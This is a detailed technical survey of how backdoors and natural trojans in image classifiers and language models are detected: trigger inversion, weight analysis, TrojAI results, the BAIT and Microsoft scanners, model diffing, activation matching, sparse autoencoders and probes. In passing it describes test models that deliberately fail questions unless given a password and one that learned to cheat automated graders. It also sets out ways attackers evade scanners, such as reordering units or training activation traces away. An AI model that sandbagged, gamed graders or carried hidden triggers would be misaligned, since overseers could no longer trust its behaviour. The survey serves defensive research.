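In examples from Khaddaj and colleagues, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a clean image classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes another more likely to label it "deer". They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled training pictures of cats. Adding a hat to a picture then made the model more likely to label it "cat". They conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

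Natural trojans are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet. The TrojAI programme could study them under more controlled conditions because its testers had trained the models themselves and knew which were clean. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors got wrong. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these were between 4% and 14% of the clean models.

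In one round of tests on text classifiers, the detectors commonly misjudged 36 of 252 clean models as backdoored, and half of those 36 were trained on the same one of 11 datasets. The misjudged models also tended to have had stronger training against adversarial examples, although this did not hold in every round. Training that makes a model more robust may therefore also make detectors more likely to flag it. These results don't prove that the models had natural trojans, since the detectors may have worked poorly on certain datasets.

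The programme's team then searched for the weaknesses directly, using gradients to design patches that caused consistent errors in a set of traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some poisoned. Large patches worked on almost every model. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, had more varied results. Some of those that worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the search started from a type of sign that the trigger affected, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong answer as the trigger.

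Once the team set aside the rediscovered triggers, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. The patches were less reliable than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

Planted triggers and patterns that occur in clean models overlap in how reliably they work, so a highly reliable pattern is not necessarily a planted one. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports patterns that worked on clean models 74% of the time for traffic signs, 81% for handwritten digits and 90% for faces. Planted triggers can also be weak. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which eight planted triggers were everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, that worked only 18% to 43% of the time.

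Models that process program code show a similar range. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for variable and function names that would change the answers of clean models. In one model that judges whether code is defective, such names reversed the answer 68% of the time on average. In two larger models that summarize code, the average success rates were 5% and 7%. Planted triggers worked close to 100% of the time on the defect-detection task. The team traced some of the natural triggers to biases in the training data, while the training procedure made little difference.

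A natural weakness can also depend on the setting rather than anything added to the input. Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate on military facilities differed markedly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They had tried many time windows and picked the one with the most striking difference, but that difference was much too large for the selection to explain.

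There is little evidence about natural trojans in large language models. TrojAI's study of them tested one clean model and three that researchers had deliberately poisoned. It measured attention, the weight a model gives to each word when processing the others, and found that the poisoned models gave more attention to their own trigger words than the clean model did. The study did not search for natural trojans, so it cannot show how common they are, and its measurement requires knowing the trigger.

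Even when a search finds a pattern, the model may still be unlikely to have a backdoor. Suppose a search would find a reliable pattern in every backdoored model, but also in one clean model in ten. If the bank put the chance of a backdoor at 1% beforehand, finding a pattern raises it only to about 9%.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, as random tests that found no failures would, because the tester did not sample the inputs from those the model will receive in use.

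A gradient search works by following slopes. If a backdoor's payload does not start to appear until five features are all present, no slope near ordinary inputs leads towards the trigger. The triggers that TrojAI's patches rediscovered evidently did not need such an exact match. However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor whose special inputs no efficient search can find without the secret.

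Prompt searches can also miss triggers for other reasons. Human red-teamers tend to try what has worked before, and an attacking language model writes plausible text, so neither is likely to produce one particular random string. A program that optimises strings might find it, but would miss a trigger that consists of a date or the absence of human supervision.

A search also needs a target. The participants in the prompt-injection competition knew which action to cause, but someone testing for a backdoor does not know what the backdoor makes the model do. If the tester rewards prompts that get the model to give dangerous instructions, the search will not move towards a trigger that makes a coding model write slightly insecure code.

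A small team can easily miss weaknesses that many people have found. Attacks on the most resistant model in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, a team making 100 independent attempts would have a 61% chance of finding nothing. Nasr and colleagues say that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a failure is stronger evidence if the testers tried hard and if they find backdoors that someone has planted to check their work.

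### Whether a buyer should care about the cause

If a tester finds a serious weakness but cannot tell whether someone planted it, there is a good case that the cause does not matter. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both equally. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial-image classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An opponent who discovers this could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch there. Users may also trigger a natural weakness by accident. In one case from Chen and colleagues, renaming a single variable made a model describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. Repair can also work without knowing the cause. *Isolate Trigger* reports that its method cut the success rates of its natural triggers to below 0.3%.

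Planted weaknesses do differ from natural ones in who can use them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas the kind of backdoor it describes works only for people who hold a secret key. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also means that the buyer's testers cannot find the weakness first. A planted weakness is also evidence that an opponent has a plan. A US Defense Science Board report, quoted in slides by the security company Veracode, says that capable attackers plant flaws in software because someone might fix an accidental flaw before the attacker needs it.

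Intent also matters for accountability. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon include intent in their definition of a software backdoor and require an analyst to show that the suspicious function was part of the developer's own version of the system. The change history of open-source software may show this, but a model's weights contain no such history.

The cause of the weakness makes little difference to whether the bank should deploy the model as it stands, because a weakness that an attacker can exploit needs fixing either way. The cause matters much more after the fix. If the fault was accidental, the bank can reasonably use the classifier after repairing and retesting it. If someone planted it, the tester may have found only one of several triggers (some TrojAI models had four), and everything else from the same supplier becomes suspect. The bank cannot tell from the pattern alone whether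 the fault was planted, so it needs evidence from outside the model, such as the training data or the supplier's records.

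## Scanning a model's weights for a hidden trigger

A backdoor scanner is a program that takes a model and returns a score for how likely it is to have a backdoor. The tester does not need to know what the backdoor would make the model do. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that would act as a trigger. Weight analysis compares statistics of the model's weights with those of other models, usually without running the model.

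### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, is the starting point for most later work on trigger inversion. It assumes that a small patch is enough to push any image into the attacker's chosen class if the classifier has a backdoor, whereas a clean classifier needs a larger change. The tester needs the model's weights and some clean images. For each class t, a gradient search solves this problem:

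minimise the average of J(x′, t) + λ · Σmᵢ, where x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · xᵢ + mᵢ · Δᵢ

The average runs over the clean images x. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern Δ. The loss J is low when the model assigns the altered image x′ to class t. The sum Σmᵢ measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

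The tester then checks whether one class has an unusually small patch. Suppose a classifier recognises nine kinds of traffic sign, and the search finds patches of 14, 72, 76, 80, 84, 88, 92, 96 and 100 pixels. The median is 84, and the median distance from it is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and uses the result, 11.9 pixels, as its unit. The smallest patch is 70 pixels, or 5.9 units, below the median. The method flags any class whose patch is more than 2 units below the median, so it flags this class but not the one with the next smallest patch, which is about 1 unit below.

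This outlier test needs several classes. With only two, both patches are equally far from the median, so each is 0.67 units away (1/1.4826), whatever their sizes. The test could never flag the bank's classifier, which can only approve or refuse. The bank would have to compare the patch sizes with those from similar classifiers it knows are clean.

The search must also run once for every class, or once for every pair of classes if the trigger might work on only one kind of image. A classifier with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs. Reese and colleagues describe a method that concentrates on the classes whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods. Object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, were even harder to scan. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the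 competition allowed ten minutes. A method designed for object detectors took a few hundred seconds.

Words are discrete, so a gradient search cannot move smoothly from one to another. One TrojAI team therefore represented each unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with shares that add up to 1 and can be adjusted smoothly. The search starts with broad mixtures and slowly shifts almost all of the share to a single token, because shifting it too early tends to leave the search stuck on a token that does not work.

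Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always takes the same form. Some TrojAI triggers changed the colours of a whole image, so a search for small patches could miss them. Reese and colleagues also mention difficulties when several triggers share a payload and when triggers look like ordinary data. Gradient searches succeed partly because small changes to an input containing the trigger have little effect on a backdoored model's output. A TrojAI team showed that an attacker who accounts for this during training can evade gradient-based scanners.

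### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis detector is a classifier whose training examples are models. The tester collects models of one type, some clean and some backdoored. For each table of weights in a model, a program computes figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the table's singular values, which describe how strongly that layer stretches its input in different directions. The tester trains an ordinary classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones using these figures, then applies it to the suspect model.

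Scanning the weights can expose, for example, a backdoor that pushes every triggered image into one class. In many networks, the last step computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features that are never negative. The attacker's class must get the highest score for any image containing the trigger, so training tends to give it unusually large positive weights. Adding up the weights for each class can then reveal the attacker's class as an outlier.

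These detectors are fast once someone has trained them. One team's program took 9 to 12 minutes to evaluate all the models in each of three rounds of malware classifiers. The main obstacle for a buyer is getting known models to train the detector on. The bank would need dozens of clean and backdoored loan classifiers similar to its own, and would probably have to train them itself. Weight analysis also produces only a score, whereas trigger inversion produces a pattern that the tester can try on new inputs.

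### How TrojAI tested the detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The final report came out in January 2026. The programme's test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion weights.

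Each round of the competition covered one task, such as classifying images or answering questions. The test team published a training set of models for building detectors, labeled by whether each model had a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept a separate test set on its own servers. Competitors submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on isolated machines without internet access, so competitors could not inspect the test models by hand. A team could submit again after roughly 12 hours, so it could adapt its detector to the test set by trial and error. The test team kept a third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

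Later rounds provided fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored example, to encourage detectors that did not depend on a large collection of similar models. A real buyer would rarely have such a collection.

NIST also changed how it scored detectors. At first, it compared the probability each detector output with the truth, using a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Competitors spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities, often just by avoiding values near 0 and 1. The programme then switched to the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still output misleading probabilities, so a score of 0.9 for a model does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that it has a backdoor.

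### Results for different kinds of model

The table gives AUCs from the final report. The weight-analysis column shows the better of two methods, one that uses many summary statistics and one that applies a linear classifier to selected weights.

| Type of model | Trigger inversion, best team | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 (five rounds) | 0.99 (one round) |
| Object detectors | 0.96 and 0.93 | 0.96 and 0.75 |
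| Smaller text models | 0.92 to 0.95 (five rounds) | 0.97 (one round) |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.95 |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.99 (three rounds) |

Reese and colleagues list the two perfect scores for agents under trigger inversion, but the method that produced them measures how much an agent's choices depend on each part of what it observes. It does not reconstruct a trigger. In a simple grid world, for example, a backdoored agent showed none of the usual aversion to walking into lava.

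The object detectors show that weight analysis depends on how closely the test models resemble the training models. They were very similar in the round with an AUC of 0.96, which used two architectures and one dataset. The other round mixed several datasets and architectures, and the AUC fell to 0.75 for the statistical method and to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing, for the linear one. Trigger inversion still reached 0.93 in that round.

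Weight analysis is also easier when all the models started from the same pretrained weights. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks trained from scratch can do similar calculations with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes this difference. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch. For a set of fine-tuned models, whose weights already lined up, it destroyed useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

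Backdoors seem to be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. One team held the dataset and type of trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew, probably because training can spread a backdoor over many small changes to the weights. The team warns that other differences between the models may explain part of the trend.

Two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00 in a round on large language models, using methods designed for such models, but the round had only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that finds all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find, because the models had learned fixed phrases so firmly that they often completed a trigger after seeing its first word. The test team later built backdoors that change the content of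 an answer less predictably. Despite the perfect scores, the report's summary calls traditional detection methods for today's largest models "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

### Overfitting and weak transfer

A detector overfits if it learns peculiarities of the models it was trained on and then does worse on new ones. To check for this in one round of image classifiers, NIST ran the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training set but poorly on the other two. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the others. The detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not been able to use repeated submissions to tailor their detectors to the test models.

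NIST also tested detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. A detector that did well in one round often did badly in another, although the task was the same. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the other two. Another team improved over time, and some of its last detectors also did well on the first round's models and reasonably well on the second's.

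Methods transferred less well between different kinds of model. Reese and colleagues say that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. The detector for agents was a partial exception. It reached an AUC of 0.98 in a randomised version of its original environment without adjustment, but both environments were variations on the same grid world.

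A published AUC therefore measures how well a detector finds backdoors made in a particular way. A buyer whose model comes from another source should expect worse results, but the TrojAI tests cannot show how much worse.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

Trigger inversion is harder in language models because the payload can be any text. A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, so the tester can try each one as the payload. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^31 possible payloads of seven tokens, and the tester would have to look for a trigger for each. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and payload together, but the methods had an average AUC of only 0.61.

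Their own method, published in 2025, looks for the payload and ignores the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence has also learned that each word of it follows the last. If someone supplies the first word, the model tends to continue the sentence even without the trigger. The scanner uses this as follows:

1. It takes a small set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default, and adds the same token to the end of each as the start of an answer.
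2. It reads the model's probabilities for the next token and averages them over the prompts.
3. It follows the most probable tokens to build up a continuation, and drops continuations that look unpromising.
4. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, and flags the model if some continuation has a very high average probability.

A clean model usually continues different prompts with different text. Its answers to a request for a recipe and a request for the news will differ, even if both start with the same word. The scanner needs only the output probabilities, so a buyer without the weights could use it if the supplier's interface provides those probabilities.

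BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. It mainly targets backdoors whose payload is the same text every time, although its evaluation also included paraphrased payloads. A coding model that inserts a different weakness into each program has no single payload text for BAIT to reconstruct.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that recovers the trigger by getting the model to reveal some of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner has four steps:

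1. **Leaking.** The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Finding repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, adds each candidate to a few prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
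4. **Deciding.** It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, so the scanner could search a limited set of fragments instead of every possible string.

The scoring step combines three measurements for a candidate x, averaged over the prompts:

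L(x) = γ · A(x) + δ · E(x) + ζ · D(x)

A true trigger should make the total low. The term A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate. In the models Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the parts of a trigger attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little.

E is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so the entropy falls sharply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer is when the candidate trigger is in the prompt. A working trigger makes that answer unlikely.

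The attention pattern may not hold for other models. Reese and colleagues describe an older kind of text classifier in which the trigger drew attention away from the rest of the text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a simpler measure, the average spread of attention, looked much the same in clean and backdoored models.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because altered versions often work. The researchers tested this with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. One model with eight billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while another model was less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also activate backdoors and that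 the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

### How well Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

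All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and payload but differed in architecture, fine-tuning method and random starting conditions. The detection rate of 88% therefore shows that the scanner works across those differences, but it gives little information about other triggers. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments the scanner extracted did not include the trigger.

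The result for clean models is also weaker than it looks, because a scanner with a false-positive rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase made its answers unusually similar. The researchers ran the clean models only through the test for fixed payloads, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. That rate matters because one of the five insecure-code detections came from a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but did not resemble the real trigger. It is hard to say how often such strings exist for clean models without running the same test on them.

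The researchers say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but they set γ and δ differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final test for each. For fixed payloads, they measured how similar the model's answers became, and for insecure code, they used the output of a program that finds security weaknesses. A buyer would not know which version to use and could run both, but both might miss a third kind of backdoor.

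The team also acknowledges that the scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore altered versions of its trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted as ownership marks, and recommends it as only one part of a wider defence. The method also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If someone edits the weights directly, as AI agents did in the November 2026 study of vision models, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

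### Scanners and unfamiliar backdoors

The Microsoft team also ran two other scanners on its fixed-output models, and both did worse than their original papers suggested. BAIT detected 92%, 77% and 43% of the backdoors in three families of models, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. It often ranked another string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

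The other scanner, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, on the theory that backdoored models pick these up more readily. It detected 0% to 67% of the backdoors, depending on the family, even when the team gave it the exact payload. The team had an interest in showing that its own scanner was better, but the results are consistent with the weak transfer that NIST found.

Microsoft's scanner has a similar weakness, because its later steps require leaked examples. In a September 2026 test reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the model's trigger was a topic discussed in a particular tone, and only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

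Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the tester already knows the payload, which makes the task easier. Their method finds changes to the model's internal activations that produce the payload, then compares these changes with concepts that researchers have identified inside the model. It recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

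### What a flag or a clean scan means

Even a good scanner gives misleading results if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoors with a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,090 flagged models, only 95 (1.9%) have a backdoor. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would discard about 53 clean models for each backdoored one. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further. If the scanner has produced a candidate trigger, the buyer can try it on new inputs, although a clean model may also have patterns that work as triggers. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, which takes little computation, and then using trigger inversion to seek firmer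 evidence.

Among the 94,910 models that pass, five have a backdoor, or about 1 in 19,000, so a clean scan cuts the risk by a factor of 19. But this assumes that the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. Suppose instead that it flags half of them only as often as it flags clean models. It then misses 50 of the 100 backdoored models, and a clean scan leaves a risk of about 1 in 1,900, a reduction by a factor of only 1.9.

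The starting risk also matters. If the software company thinks that 1 in 10 models from anonymous strangers has a backdoor, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor to 68%. A clean scan lowers it to 1 in 172 if the scanner works equally well on all backdoors, but only to about 1 in 18 if it does no better than chance on half of them.

The scanner in this example is better than most in the TrojAI results. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 95% of backdoors with 5% false positives requires an AUC of about 0.99. An AUC of 0.93, which was typical of trigger inversion, means detecting about 67% of backdoors at the same false-positive rate. A clean scan would then reduce the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about 3.

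Improving a scanner's detection of familiar backdoors helps only up to a point. If a share u of all backdoors gives the same scan results as clean models, a clean scan can reduce the odds that a model has a backdoor by a factor of at most 1/u, even if the scanner detects every other backdoor. Published tests cannot measure u, because it depends on which backdoors attackers choose to plant, and attackers can test their models against a published scanner before releasing them.

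## Auditing language models by comparison and by their internal states

A scanner that reconstructs triggers has no string to find if the backdoor does not respond to a particular one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 18 poisoned models that gave biased answers whenever they performed a certain task. A published trigger-reconstruction scanner flagged none of them and scored them no higher than eight clean models, although it recovered fragments of the biased content.

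Auditing is a broader search for hidden behaviour, and it does not require the exact trigger. An auditor may compare the model with a related one, examine its activations, or study its answers to questions. The result is usually a clue, such as a suspicious topic, which the auditor then has to test.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, known as the base. An auditor who has both can ask what the fine-tuning changed without knowing the trigger, the payload or the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors:

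- A weight comparison subtracts the base's weights from the suspect's and looks for the directions in which they changed most.
- An activation comparison runs both models on ordinary text and averages the difference between their activations.
- An output comparison also uses ordinary text, and lists the tokens whose scores the suspect raises most often. It needs only the models' scores for the next token, whereas the other two need the weights.

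For each table of weights W, the weight comparison breaks the change into simple parts:

W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The parts are ordered from largest to smallest. When the activity entering the table matches a part's pattern v, that part adds σ times the direction u to what the layer passes on. To interpret u, the auditor estimates how adding it would change the model's final output and lists the words it would make more likely. The best results came from the J++-lens, a recent tool for this step that accounts for the average effect of the later layers.

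The researchers planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion weights. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 in total. For 11 of the 12, the weight comparison ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in the top ten of 72,558 words. The table shows the highest rank of such a word for a backdoor that made the model bring up whales.

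| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, with no effect on the answers | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the weights that read a layer's input trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing activations or outputs can reveal a backdoor only if it leaves traces on ordinary text, and an attacker can train those traces away. Comparing weights relies on both models having their units in the same order, so reordering the units fills the difference with noise. No method withstood both kinds of evasion. An attacker could also use both on the same model, because reordering the units after training doesn't change what the model computes. An auditor might be able to undo the reordering by matching each unit with its closest counterpart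 in the base model.

These ranks also make the auditor's job look easier than it is. The researchers knew which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of mostly meaningless tokens. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they used an adapter to plant a backdoor that switched off refusals, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A related method that looks for the trigger itself also ranked it high in several controls. A comparison shows what the fine-tuning taught the model, so the auditor still has to check whether any candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

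The software company could compare its edited coding model with the original. But the stranger's stated purpose was to make the model refuse less, so words about refusal would probably top the list with or without a backdoor.

### Whether the base can be trusted

Comparing a model with its base assumes the base is clean. If the base already had the backdoor, both models have it, so it doesn't appear in the difference between them. The software company can therefore check what the stranger changed, but not what the original developer did. The bank has no base to compare with, because its supplier trained the classifier directly on loan records.

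A September 2026 study by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, partly relaxes this assumption. Its method needs the suspect's weights and some public model that the auditor believes to be clean, which need not be the suspect's actual base. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand ordinary prompts.
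2. Run the copy and the suspect on a wide range of test prompts.
3. Rank the test prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. One of the study's two scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))),

where aₗ and bₗ are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, so the score is zero when they do so at every layer.

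The researchers tested 12 models with seven to nine billion weights. Eight had backdoors, and other teams had planted four of those. The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten on subjects such as education policy or the death of a parent. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

For all eight backdoors, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the scores of similar prompts matter more. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about 3 above, although neither kind met the full trigger condition. Another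 backdoor needed two conditions together, and groups of prompts related to each condition ranked towards the top separately.

To measure the whole ranking, the study used a score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. Results for the other four models varied:

- One model deliberately failed multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The multiple-choice group stood out by more than 12 standard deviations, so an auditor would not have needed the password.
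- A model that had learned to cheat automated graders reacted most to prompts that disclosed how its answers would be graded. Its fine-tuning had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so the method may have detected only that training.
- Politically sensitive topics about China ranked first for a Qwen model, but the signal for a DeepSeek model was weak. The researchers do not claim that anyone planted either behaviour.

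The team tried the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model, and only one of the 512 samples was related, a question about the title of the fourth book. It would not have activated the backdoor because it expressed no enthusiasm. When the samples were ranked by activation difference, this question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Free sampling might therefore supply candidates for the activation method to rank, but the evidence is one sample from one model.

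To test evasion, the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and activated by mistake 8% of the time. A stronger setting moved the group to 86th and cut the success rate to 13%. The team concludes that the signal is hard to hide without damaging the backdoor, but calls this analysis preliminary. A 48% success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly.

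The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. When the team audited two Qwen backdoors using a Llama model as the clean model, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. The method also gives little help in locating a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a trigger has no related topics. Some group will always rank first, even for a clean model, so an auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look but cannot conclude from it that a backdoor exists.

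### Sparse autoencoders

A model represents many things at once in the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits them into features, which often correspond to something a person can recognise. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each h is that feature's strength. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. The auditor needs access to the model's activations and a large amount of text to train the autoencoder on.

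In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained autoencoders on the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The model had 360 million weights and a backdoor that made it write insecure code. The best feature flagged a quarter of the inputs that contained the trigger and none that didn't (recall 25%, precision 1.0), for a combined score of 0.40. Crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on both models' activations side by side, mostly scored below 0.03.

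The scoring rule partly produced these figures, as Kumar acknowledges. Each feature flagged the 5% of inputs on which it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could flag only 125 of those 500, for a recall of 25% and a score of 0.40. The result does show that some feature was strongest only on triggered inputs. But Kumar picked it out of thousands by using labels of which inputs had the trigger, which an auditor would not have.

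A feature that detects the trigger may not control the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* on models with one billion and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped, and added features to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

In the larger model, one feature in the attention part of a layer identified the French trigger perfectly. But adding features from the same autoencoder produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them did not stop the model from switching to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its results to, gave much more control. In one run, adding a single feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. Removing the selected features cut the rate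 of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

Tests with the German trigger also showed that being able to stop a behaviour does not mean being able to start it. Removing features reduced German output from 92% to zero in one run, but in layer-by-layer tests, adding a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. A feature that detects a trigger is a useful clue for an auditor, but deleting it may leave the backdoor working.

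Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who does not know the trigger. Some features still separated triggered prompts from others well. However, the researchers used triggered prompts to identify those features, so the test does not show that such an auditor could find them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is simpler than an autoencoder. It computes one weighted sum of a model's activations, w · x + c, and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. To choose the weights w, the auditor can take pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the intent is harmful, and find the direction that separates their activations. The auditor needs white-box access but very little computing power.

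In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes built from generic pairs could predict when a sleeper agent, a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, was about to misbehave. The pairs did not have to contain the trigger. But as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the auditor still needs a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. A probe for harmful intent may miss a backdoor that makes a model praise one company's products.

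In later work on the language-switching models, Antoun and colleagues report that the signal from the French trigger passed through the middle layers in directions that ordinary probes for language did not detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite work showing that an attacker who expects a defence based on activations can evade it.

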